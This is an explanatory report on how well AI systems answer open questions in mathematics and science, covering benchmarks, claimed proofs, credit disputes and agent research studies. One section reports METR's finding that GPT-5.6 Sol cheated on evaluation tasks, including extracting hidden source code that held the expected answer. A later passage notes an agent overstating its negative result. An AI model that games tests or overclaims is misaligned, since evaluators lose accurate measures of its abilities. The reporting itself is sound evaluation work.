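If the curve is extended to research questions that take a year, the result depends heavily on its shape. In the example above, a task of 2,000 working hours would have about a 0.14% chance of success, or one in 720. LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant chance of a fatal error per minute, also fits a 50% horizon of one hour, but its predicted chance of success at 2,000 hours is practically zero. METR's tasks stop at about a day, so there is little reason to trust either extrapolation.

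The test also worked badly for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that this model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
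| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly three times, failing three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if we discard those attempts. The actual results were even more sensitive to this choice because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks.

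METR didn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI progress. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The measurement dates from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Longer tasks would help measure newer models, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each task to learn how long it takes.

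### From known answers to open questions

Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself show that a system could do research on its own. An exam question gives a good deal of information that an open question doesn't. A FrontierMath problem indicates that an answer exists and what type of object it is, whereas someone trying to settle a conjecture doesn't know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

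FrontierMath also gives full marks for a correct number, regardless of how the model found it. Suppose a problem is to count the arrangements of some object for $n = 100$. A model could compute the first eight cases, notice a pattern and use it to get the right number without proving that the pattern continues. On an open question, the same method would produce only a conjecture.

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 test whether a system can find its own method. FrontierMath problems come without instructions for solving them, and ARC-AGI-3 games come without even a stated goal. But whoever wrote a FrontierMath problem already had a way to solve it, and people can finish the ARC-AGI-3 games. The ARC Prize Foundation has also said that saturating its benchmark isn't proof of AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in a way that the real world isn't.

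Another difference is that a researcher has to decide when to stop, either because an answer is good enough or because an approach has failed. A game shows when the player has completed a level, and a FrontierMath attempt ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of tokens. If the researcher's answer is a formal proof, Lean can check it.

Without an external check, we would have to rely partly on the model's own confidence. Humanity's Last Exam tests how well that confidence matches accuracy by asking for a percentage along with each answer. At launch, every model had a calibration error above 70%, which means roughly that its stated confidence was more than 70 percentage points away from its actual accuracy. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that calibration error can also mislead, since a model that always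 gave a wrong answer with 0% confidence would have no calibration error. Even good calibration on exam questions might not carry over to open questions, which have no answer key to check it against.

High scores on FrontierMath seem to have signaled progress on open mathematics. GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4 in September 2026, the same month another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. ARC-AGI-3 scores were a poorer guide to that progress. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, before the company noticed how badly the model was doing at the benchmark's puzzle games.

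We can't make even this rough comparison for philosophy. A model could answer every humanities question on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, and we would still have little evidence about whether it could make progress on free will, because the exam's rules excluded such questions.

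## Open problems in mathematics: what has been solved, how often, and with how much human help

AI systems answered many open questions in mathematics in 2026, so we don't have to infer much about their ability there from exam scores. Three of the answers are famous enough that we know roughly how they came about: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. People contributed different things to each, so "solved by AI" doesn't mean the same thing in all three cases.

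### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map takes a point to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. For example, one such map takes $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2,\ y)$, and another undoes it by taking $(u, v)$ to $(u - v^2,\ v)$. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume around each point. For the first map, it equals 1 everywhere.

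The Jacobian conjecture was that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original. Ott-Heinrich Keller formally stated it in 1939. According to The Week, Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century.

A single polynomial map can refute the Jacobian conjecture if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and it sends two different points to the same point, which means it has no inverse. Nobody found such a map for 87 years, but a computer can check a proposed one in moments by computing the determinant and evaluating the polynomials at the two points.

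Alpöge's friend Akhil Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture to him. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge worked on it with Claude Fable 5 during the football World Cup final on 19 July. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) says that others had verified the counterexample by the time Kevin Buzzard woke in London the next morning. On 20 July, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the three-dimensional map in Isabelle, a proof assistant that doesn't share Lean's code. Lean checks appeared the same day, and the conjecture has been settled since then.

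The people involved seem to have done little here beyond asking a famous question. Alpöge may have steered the model more than he mentioned in his short post, but the search probably took hours rather than weeks.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density with velocity $u$ and pressure $p$, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

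where $\nu$ is the viscosity, $f$ is any outside force, and the units make the density 1. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D are that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

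OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer and thinner. The fluid's speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is making several enormous terms in the equations cancel precisely enough that the remaining force is still smooth. The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

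OpenAI's announcement of 8 September describes the work roughly as follows:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems, and asked separate groups for a proof and for a disproof of Navier–Stokes.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, can break down even with no outside force.
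3. The researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this help.

The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. According to this account, OpenAI's staff chose the problem, decided which results the agents should build on and moved computing power to the most promising work, but nobody supplied any ideas about fluids.

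The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. Translating the proof into Lean took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". These figures don't include training the model, and OpenAI may pay much less for its own computing than it charges customers.

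The Lean code compiled, and NPR quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, saying there seemed to be a consensus that the result was correct. But in December, UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, a Ukrainian report of a BBC story, said people hadn't yet checked it as confidently as the Riemann proof. A stronger result may make this less important. On 20 November, according to Understanding AI, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced their own solution to the problem, which went further than OpenAI's.

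### Who deserves the credit for Navier–Stokes

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working towards a solution to the same problem before OpenAI started. Their approach, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, uses an outside force to make the fluid break down. Buckmaster took it up with Alpöge about a year before OpenAI's announcement, according to Scientific American. On 15 August 2026 the pair used it to show that the Euler equations with a smooth outside force can break down. They had help from language models, including Claude and OpenAI's models.

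Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of the pair's method and adopted it. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a rival. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports Bubeck's reply that the allegations were "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

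Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's final proof uses a method similar to the pair's. That is only weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas were already public and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's Euler result is some evidence of independence, because it covers the case with no outside force, a different result from the pair's, and Bubeck said the method was totally different. But it doesn't show where the later idea of using a force came from, and outsiders can't trace that without OpenAI's records.

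Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the rumour was a form of human help. Anyone who hears that a famous problem has been solved learns that it is probably within reach and may be worth spending millions of dollars on. Without the rumour, OpenAI would have had to risk that money not knowing whether any of the problems could be solved. The dispute also gives mathematicians a reason not to use an AI company's tools on unpublished work if the company might compete with them.

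### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem long before Claude existed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he called it his dream in an interview after he graduated from Harvard in 2014. He also supplied the starting point, a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about finite number systems.

In those systems, the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many solutions certain equations can have. Stepanov's method is to construct a nonzero polynomial of degree $D$ that has a zero of order at least $m$ at each of the $N$ solutions. Counting repeats, a polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so

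$$N \leq \frac{D}{m}.$$

If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and a zero of order 10 at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

Stepanov took derivatives to show that a zero has a high order. Whole numbers have no derivatives of this kind, so his argument doesn't carry over directly to the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end. He hasn't yet mastered some of the mathematics, including higher-rank automorphic forms, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

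Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says the work took about six weeks. The last entry in Alpöge's timeline, dated 16 November, is "GRH", for generalised Riemann hypothesis. The generalised version extends the Riemann hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

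Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis in August with much less human help. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 agents do the vetting, while Anthropic's staff did little more than encourage it. It raised the proven share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis, but James Maynard said at the time that none of these approaches had a path to the full result. Even a proven share of 100% wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can make up 0% of an infinite set, just as perfect squares make up 0% of the whole numbers.

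The August and November attempts are the closest we have to a comparison of Claude with and without an expert's approach. They suggest that Alpöge's idea mattered a great deal, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The model may have improved between attempts, and the second attempt may have used more computing power.

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 Lean files. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, a Spanish article, goes through four questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about any Lean proof:

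1. Is the statement the right one? It was the one-line definition already in Mathlib, which Alpöge didn't write.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. Does it prove exactly that statement? The tool comparator confirmed that it does.
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Every checking program accepted it, including one that took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

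Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran many of these checks and put the chance of an error at approximately zero. The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that the checks covered five main theorems, including the results on Dirichlet L-functions. They don't extend to wider families of L-functions, so some conjectures also called "generalised Riemann" remain open.

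As of December, Alpöge hadn't published an account that people could read from beginning to end. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to give him the prize. According to International Business Times, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI. The rules also require general acceptance by mathematicians and a two-year wait after publication, so the institute couldn't pay out before December 2028 even if it had no doubts about Claude's role.

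People might have settled the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, said in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that he didn't think any human was about to find this proof. But Understanding AI reports that hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, written by Alessandro Maria Masullo without AI. Mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft. If it holds up, Claude's result would still be remarkable, but AI would have reached the answer at about the same time as people, rather than finding one that was out of their reach.

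### How often AI systems solve open problems

To estimate a success rate, we need a list of problems chosen before the systems tried them. Announced successes aren't enough, because they may be selected. OpenAI described the ten results it published in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, as a selection.

Epoch AI made a list of open problems from those left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty from the 652 still open on a website that tracks them. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so grading doesn't require an answer key. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

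Epoch AI tested five AI systems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (2.9%), and the other four systems solved none. Astra reportedly solved five if Epoch AI's other attempts are counted.

Two successes are too few to pin down a rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. If a system solves a share $\hat p$ of $n$ problems, the interval is

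$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$. For 2 out of 68, the middle of the interval is 5.5% and each side extends 4.6 percentage points, so it runs from about 0.8% to 10%. For 0 out of 68, it runs from 0% to about 5%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly here. It would give a lower limit below zero for Astra, and for the other systems it would give an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, as if 68 failures proved that success was impossible.

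The intervals overlap, so this test is weak evidence that Astra was better than the others. If all five systems were equally good and two of their 340 attempts succeeded, both successes would come from the same system about 20% of the time.

The intervals describe how well a system would do on this set, or on problems very like these, with the same budget. They don't give the chance that AI could solve an open problem in topology or geometry, for several reasons:

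- Bloom didn't choose the problems at random. He looked for interesting and difficult ones, so the average open Erdős problem may be easier.
- AI systems had already been solving Erdős problems for months. The easiest ones had gone before August, and the rate on the problems that remained was probably lower as a result.
- Every problem has a statement that people could write in Lean. Many research questions depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet.
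- OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes would have cost about 20,000 times as much as the $300 budget, at public prices.

Epoch AI could narrow the interval for these 68 problems by running the same test more often, but that would not remove any of the limitations above, because the set of problems would stay the same.

Later results show how much the budget and time limit can matter. Epoch AI (2026) records every solution, whoever finds it. By about the end of October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%. Some of these solutions may have come from people working without AI, so the figure isn't an AI success rate. It does suggest that an average problem on the list might be solved much sooner than one would expect from a 3% score in a short, cheap test.

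Each solution also slightly weakens the problem set as a test, because future models may have been trained on it. The models that Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October couldn't have memorised any of the answers, because none had training data from after June.

### Marking answers when nobody has the key

Lean makes the Erdős set easy to grade, but most open questions can't be written in Lean. Two other designs try to test AI systems on questions without a published answer.

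*UQ* (Nie et al., 2025) collects 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, in subjects ranging from mathematics and computer science to history and science fiction. Language models first screen the proposed answers. For example, a model may check the facts and logic, or try to reconstruct the question from the answer to see whether the two match. Several judgements may have to agree before an answer passes. Experts can then examine passing answers on a public platform, where the verdict can change as more people review them.

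The design relies on models being better at spotting a bad answer than at writing a good one. The best model in the original study passed the screening on 15% of the questions, or about 75 of the 500. People still have to check the answers that pass, so 15% is not necessarily the share it answered correctly. Experts checked some of the passing answers and found correct ones among them. UQ's advantage is its range, which can include questions about history. Its weakness is that a persuasive wrong answer can get past the models, and it may be a long time before a qualified person reads it.

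First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, used ten questions that mathematicians had answered in their own research but had not published. The mathematicians kept their proofs encrypted during the challenge. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), entrants had a week to get answers from their AI models. A model couldn't have memorised the proofs, and experts who already knew one way to answer each question could judge the attempts.

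OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the ten questions had been open for years before the organisers solved them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and, after consulting experts, thought at least five attempts were probably correct. It had also believed a sixth was correct until outside mathematicians' comments changed its mind, which shows that even specialists can mistake a wrong proof written in ordinary prose for a correct one.

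First Proof falls between an exam and a test on open questions. Entrants could count on every question having an answer short enough for a person to find and write down, which nobody can assume of an Erdős problem. But the questions came from ordinary research, so they are a better guide than a famous conjecture to what a mathematician might ask on a typical day.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts, or 706 significant results by Understanding AI's count. Experts can't examine that many papers as closely as they examined ten First Proof questions.

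The Lean code partly shows how many of the results are right. It states the paper's main theorem for about 250 of them, roughly a third of the release, though somebody still has to read each formal statement.

We depend on human readers to find errors in the roughly 400 papers without any code. The three retractions so far are less than 1% of these papers, but the true error rate is probably higher, because readers can't find errors in papers they haven't read. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many of these papers a specialist has read in full.

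The most important papers have had much more attention. One claimed to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros, a special kind of zero of L-functions, don't exist. Mathematicians had failed to prove this for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes how several of them posted simpler proofs within weeks. A different proof of the same result is a strong check, but few of the 722 are famous enough to get one.

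Nor do 722 manuscripts give us a success rate without a count of the problems the model tried.

### Whether a proof that nobody understands is an answer

Some mathematicians doubt that a proof has answered the question even when it is certainly correct. Maynard told NPR that Navier–Stokes "wasn't about only answering this problem" but about the human understanding behind it. Gómez-Serrano complained that OpenAI's 166-page paper didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thought it didn't yet teach mathematicians much but could help the field after serious rewriting.

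Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement on 11 September criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. A company can demonstrate its model's ability by being first with a correct proof, while mathematicians usually want a proof they can learn from. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's haste had forced him to publish his own results before the writing was good enough. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and explain its results, but the group won't advise the company on how fast to pursue new ones.

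In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which would be a great feat of engineering but wouldn't be mountaineering. The comparison works if the purpose of mathematics is the process of working things out, but it works less well for somebody who needs the result.

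Many people do need to know. Mathematicians have proved a large number of theorems on the condition that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and those theorems don't depend on why it's true. For example, there is a method, due to Gary Miller and Eric Bach, for deciding whether a number $n$ is prime by running a simple test with every whole number up to $2(\ln n)^2$. If $n$ has about 100 digits, that means about 106,000 tests. The guarantee that this many tests are enough depended on the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's proof removes the condition, and the method will be just as reliable whether or not anybody ever understands the proof. (Mathematicians already had another fast method with an unconditional guarantee, so nobody's software needed to wait for this.)

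Human understanding hasn't always provided certainty either. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014. In such cases, a machine check gives better grounds for believing a theorem than a human reading does. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer is much pickier than he is. He also says that he doesn't yet understand the Riemann proof and will have to do that work himself.

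The two sides are mostly talking about different questions, since mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not why. Maynard is right that they valued the hypothesis largely because they expected to learn something from its proof. The proof is therefore incomplete as a contribution to mathematics, but the truth of the hypothesis is just as settled.

AI systems appear close to the best mathematicians, or past them, when measured by the number of problems solved, but further away when measured by the number of explanations a specialist could use. A mathematician's unreadable manuscript would also count for little on the second measure.

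An explanation may follow a proof fairly quickly. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May was short enough for specialists to absorb, and Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. The Landau–Siegel proof took a little longer to understand. Ben Green of Oxford found a much more elegant version by discussing it with Astra, and said he claimed no human originality. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to rework Green's argument into a three-page proof. Both versions came within about five weeks of OpenAI's release.

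Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. This suggests that AI can help people understand a proof as well as find one. But Kerr and Green knew the subject well enough to recognise a good explanation, and a student might not notice a gap in the model's explanation.

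The Riemann proof will be a harder test. Even the shortened version is 76,000 lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to take in by reading it. Conrey expects there will be simpler proofs. Until someone finds one, mathematicians can use the theorem but can't say with confidence which of the proof's ideas would help with the next problem.

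## Open questions in experimental science and machine-learning research

A formal proof can settle a mathematical question by itself, but in most other fields researchers have to run tests and decide what the results mean. Their work has roughly five steps:

1. Choosing a question
2. Forming a hypothesis
3. Designing and running a test
4. Interpreting the result
5. Convincing other researchers

AI systems do some of these steps much better than others. This is clearest in machine-learning research, because its experiments are programs an agent can run without a laboratory.

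### Research with no score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured, and whether people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics processors to write its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

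The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The authors rejected both papers anyway, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They had no complaint about the first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas. Their objections were mostly to the third and fourth steps:

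- In the personas paper, the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and used a measure that might have been circular. David Africa, one of the original authors, called the choices "bizarre".
- In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original, called this a kind of "proof by example".

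Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

The agents' logs show that they gave up on ideas too early. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, after small tests, and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never accepted one. It raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

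If models can recognise bad research better than they can avoid producing it, developers could use the models' reviews as a training reward. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Two cases can't establish a success rate. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and one that succeeded 77% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The reviews are better evidence than the count, because both papers fell well short for similar reasons. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures. This makes it less likely that a faulty harness explains the results, but the sample is still only two questions.

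The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research, and the study predates GPT-6 Astra.

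### Research with a score to improve

The same model did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study covered ten kinds of bad model behavior, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and saw its score.

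On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed across three to five benchmarks. Closing 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps gives a mean of zero, while closing half of each gives 50%, so a method has to work on all of them. For all ten failures, the top methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

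For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this.

This result doesn't show that the agents have better ideas than the researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a proposal but never saw a score, so they couldn't use one to revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods per failure, compared with about four human ideas. If every method were equally good and noise in the scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 would score about 13 points above average by luck, and the best of four only about 5. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison for these reasons.

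The costs are easier to compare. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model use. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. A company that only wanted a higher score might reasonably choose the agents, even if each human idea were better than the average machine idea.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and found that those runs did no better than runs where agents chose their own direction. But both sets of agents had read the same published research, so both were relying on human ideas.

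The two studies gave the agents different parts of the work:

| Step | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People | People |
| Forming a hypothesis | Agents | Agents |
| Designing the test | Agents, with poor choices of data | People, who chose the benchmarks |
| Running the test | Agents | Agents |
| Interpreting the result | Agents, who claimed too much | Mostly a fixed score |
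| Convincing others | Original authors rejected both papers | Not part of the comparison |

Agents built on the same model succeeded on questions where people had already defined success, and failed on questions where the agents had to define it themselves. This fits the view that AI advances fastest where a program can check the answer, but the questions also differed in other ways.

Much AI safety research has no benchmark to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automating this research could produce work that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study didn't hide their negative results, which is reassuring. But one of them claimed that a few failed attempts proved something impossible, and a reader who knew the subject less well than Nguyen might have believed it.

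### What AI companies' own data show

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under that definition, people still do the first step and much of the third. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

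OpenAI also reported that, over six months, its researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks, so the share completed without help was lower among all tasks than among successful ones. For example, if 70% of such tasks succeeded and 55% of the successes needed help, the agents would have completed about 32% of all the tasks unaided.

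In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam points out that OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes. From benchmark results, he would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

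He is probably right that it's harder, but the ratio is very uncertain. A researcher watching an agent may step in to save time even when the agent would have succeeded anyway. Researchers may also give better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. The data also end in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. eWeek notes that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

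METR spent 11 weeks examining how AI affects research at Anthropic. Its main estimate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the company's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Staff who used the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be roughly right because, by Amdahl's law, making about half of the work 12 times faster would make the whole 1.9 times faster.

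However, the estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, according to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

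The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this to change soon. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles the mathematics AI already excels at, because it has many easy improvements that an agent can find by persistent trying. If he is right, agents could greatly speed up AI research without the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking. Chen and colleagues' results support him for problems that have a good metric to optimise. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the companies' research consists of such problems, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know either.

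### The dispute over an enzyme system

Biologists have had a similar argument about what an AI system contributed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found an unusual reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. It was next to a long series of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic called the system ART. Researchers also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA.

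According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), explains why this approach might find things that other searches miss. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, whereas Claude read the DNA directly and noticed a feature nobody had asked about.

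Claude therefore contributed at the second step. People had chosen the type of enzyme, and nobody has yet shown what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results don't demonstrate gene editing.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. He told the New York Times that they had found its key parts more than a year earlier but hadn't published, and that they had used Claude for three years and shared their findings with it (republished in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The Insider's Russian report, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года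 изучал*, adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

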